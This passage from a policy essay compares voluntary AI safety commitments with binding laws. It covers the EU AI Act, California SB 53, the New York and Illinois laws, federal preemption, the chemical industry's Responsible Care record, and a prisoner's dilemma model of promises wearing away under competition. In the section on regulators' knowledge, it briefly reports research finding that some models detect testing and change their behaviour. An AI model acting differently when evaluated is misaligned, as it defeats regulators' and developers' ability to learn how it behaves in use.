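| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | A safety framework, reviewed at least yearly; a changelog for each update | The EU's AI Office receives frameworks and can evaluate models; signatories should also use independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; justify material changes; protect whistleblowers | None required; developers must disclose whether they used one |
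| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, with a state oversight office | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Much the same | An independent audit every year |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the New York date from KPMG. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three state laws as an apparently deliberate set, each adding to the one before. Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reports that industry lobbyists encouraged this because matching state laws could serve as a national standard.

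These laws change less for companies that had already published a framework than for large developers that had not. The main change for companies with a framework is that they now risk a fine if they stop publishing it or lie about following it.

CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed and those close to existing industry practice passed. Governor Newsom vetoed a 2024 California bill that would have required some developers to test their models and be able to shut them down. Legislators in California and New York added mandatory outside checks to their later bills, then removed them. Illinois kept its audits, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check companies against the companies' own standards. A company that changes "we will test 1,000 scenarios" to "we will test an appropriate number" could run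 50 and still pass.

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) supports SB 53 on related grounds, arguing that companies choose their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, the state checks it, and legislators can later base stricter rules on it. This plan depends on the state's checks, and much of the evidence will be hard to use if companies can revise their frameworks without saying what changed.

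The three state laws do little for the patient, the teenager, the cyclist or the warehouse worker, because they address catastrophes. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the models. For injuries to individuals, managing risks in those industries probably matters more, since a model developer's framework won't cover a hospital's staffing or a warehouse's shift rules.

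### Who gets to make the rules in America

Congress could override ("preempt") many state AI laws, because under the US Constitution a federal statute takes priority over state laws that conflict with it. An executive order can't do this on its own. Congress has so far not passed such a statute. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but dropped it.

The Trump administration has therefore tried other means, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and cut off some broadband funding to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would override state laws like Colorado's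 AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission lacks the power to do this.

No court appears to have settled the question, but the pressure may already have had an effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. The new version relies mainly on notices, and EPIC said it removed many safety and testing requirements. Legislators had other reasons to reconsider the law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

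The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. A draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for deployers and users, or protections for minors.

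On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but stricter ones would remain in force. If a federal law required frameworks but no audits, an ordinary override would end Illinois's audits, while a floor would keep them. A floor is harder to apply when the two laws are strict about different things, such as when a state law requires faster incident reports and the federal law requires better audits.

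The usual argument for overriding state AI laws is that companies can't reasonably follow fifty sets of rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating. States have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center, so the worry is reasonable. The argument is weakest, though, for the frontier laws, which states deliberately made nearly alike. The chatbot laws for minors differ much more from state to state and are the hardest part of the patchwork to follow, but the FRONTIER Act, as written, would leave them in place.

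Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and many members of the new Congress want stricter rules. Any bill would need to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Unless Congress and the president agree, state laws stay in force.

### What the chemical industry's promises achieved

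The chemical industry has a much longer record of voluntary safety promises than AI developers. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical manufacturers' association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. Members had to sign up, but for years nobody from outside checked whether they followed the codes, and the association did not expel members that failed to follow them.

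Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, a voluntary programme attracts companies that want a better reputation without doing the work to improve.

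Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't fully separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this and found an even worse result. Members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents, with membership cutting the likelihood of one by about 69%. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and stops production, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. The programme may have helped companies do what was already in their interest, such as sharing ways to prevent explosions.

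If that explanation is right, AI companies' promises should work best for hazards that also hurt the company. When a driverless taxi injures somebody in public, its operator can lose its permit, as Cruise did. The developer of a chatbot that tells a patient having a heart attack to go to bed usually faces no consequences, because nobody connects the harm to the advice. Companion apps may be worse still, because a teenager's harmful dependence on the app also keeps them using it.

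### The case for binding rules

The main argument for binding rules is that competition wears promises away. It has four premises:

1. Safeguards cost money or delay a launch.
2. Customers can't easily tell which company has good safeguards.
3. A company that skips them therefore gains on rivals that don't.
4. A company can abandon a promise without a penalty.

Wildeford compares the result to the prisoner's dilemma in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. In that dilemma, each side does what is best for itself, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The invented figures below show the annual profits of two chatbot companies in millions of dollars, with the first company's profit listed first.

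| | Rival tests fully | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 90 and 90 | 70 and 120 |
| Company skips tests | 120 and 70 | 80 and 80 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more if it skips the tests: 120 instead of 90, or 80 instead of 70. The rival reasons in the same way, so both skip and earn 80, though both would have earned 90 if they had tested. A penalty changes this if it costs the company more, on average, than the largest gain from skipping:

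chance of being caught × fine > 30

If a violation is worth $30 million to a company and the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $300 million to deter it. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small unless the company committed hundreds of violations. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover would be enough for a company with a turnover above $10 billion. If the regulator caught one offender in two, the necessary fine would fall to $60 million, so adding inspectors can deter violations more than raising the maximum fine.

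Premises 2 and 4 are the easiest to dispute. Customers notice some failures, particularly car crashes, and a company that breaks a public promise may face a lawsuit for deception. Companies also sometimes hold back when no law requires it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to The Next Web. But a Google DeepMind employee quoted in the same report thought that only the leading companies were in a position to pause, and questioned whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

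Companies have also dropped past promises under competitive pressure. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then withdrew the pledge in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford grants that the change may have been justified. Even so, it shows how little a promise constrains a company once keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage.

### The case for starting with promises

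Those who prefer voluntary commitments, at least at first, usually reason as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best.
2. A detailed law fixes one method in place.
3. Legislatures are slow to correct mistakes.
4. Regulators know less about the systems than the companies do.

An early law is likely to entrench a bad testing method. A legislature writing a testing rule for medical chatbots in 2023 might well have chosen medical exam questions, the standard benchmark at the time. Bean and colleagues later showed that these questions were a poor test. Developers would have spent money on passing the wrong test and could have cited the law as proof of safety.

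Voluntary commitments let companies try several methods, and legislators can then write the ones that work into law. Wildeford points out that airlines followed voluntary standards before the US government made many of them mandatory. A common practice can also gain legal force without a statute, because courts often judge negligence by what careful companies in the industry do.

The second premise is the weakest, because a law doesn't have to prescribe a method. It can require companies to make a system acceptably safe and let them choose the tests, as British workplace law does. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends roughly this for frontier AI. It proposes making broad principles compulsory at first, having regulators and outsiders closely monitor how companies apply them, and moving to detailed rules as knowledge improves.

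They acknowledge that their advice rests on several assumptions. One is that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, which is reasonable for OpenAI but doubtful for a five-person company that makes a companion app and has no lawyer. Another is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That seems right for chatbots, because an official who couldn't design a good test for missed emergencies could still notice that a company had tested only single messages.

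The fourth premise, that regulators know little, is true but partly circular. They know little because companies don't have to tell them much. A disclosure law is one way to fix that, though it may not be enough for the most advanced models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that some models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even a regulator with full access might not learn how a model behaves in use. Companies face the same problem when they test their own models, so it is a weak reason to rely on voluntary commitments instead.

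The argument also applies much less to hazards with an obvious remedy, such as the faulty trigger for ChatGPT Health's crisis banner.

A separate objection is that rules help large companies by burdening small ones. If an audit costs every company $2 million, it takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. OpenAI made this argument in 2025 when it wanted fewer state requirements. A year later it asked California to add monitoring and security duties to SB 53, and Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such costs could become a "moat" against competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary.

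SB 53 avoids most of the problem by applying its main duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. This makes sense for catastrophic risks, because few small companies can afford to train the most capable models. For companion apps, a revenue threshold has the same weakness as the audit exemption in Adam's Law. Legislators could instead base duties on how many people use a product and what it does, and give small companies free test cases to lower their compliance costs.

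### When each approach works

Promises and laws fail for different reasons, so the better choice depends on the hazard.

| Condition | Voluntary commitments can work if | Binding rules can work if |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays when the system fails | The company does, through lost sales, permits or lawsuits | Users or bystanders do, and the law makes the company pay |
| Competition | Rivals have made the same promise, or customers can see who kept it | The rule covers every serious rival, including small and foreign ones |
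| Knowledge | Good methods are still emerging and companies share what they learn | The remedy is clear, or the law sets a general duty that a regulator can apply |
| Wording | The promise is specific enough for an outsider to say that the company broke it | The company can't escape by rewording its policy or deciding that it is exempt |
| Checking | The company publishes evidence and lists every change to its promises | Inspectors have access, staff and a reason to look |
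| Penalties | Breaking the promise costs more than keeping it | The fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule |
| Timing | The company can act before a law is ready | The law takes effect while people are still using the systems it covers |
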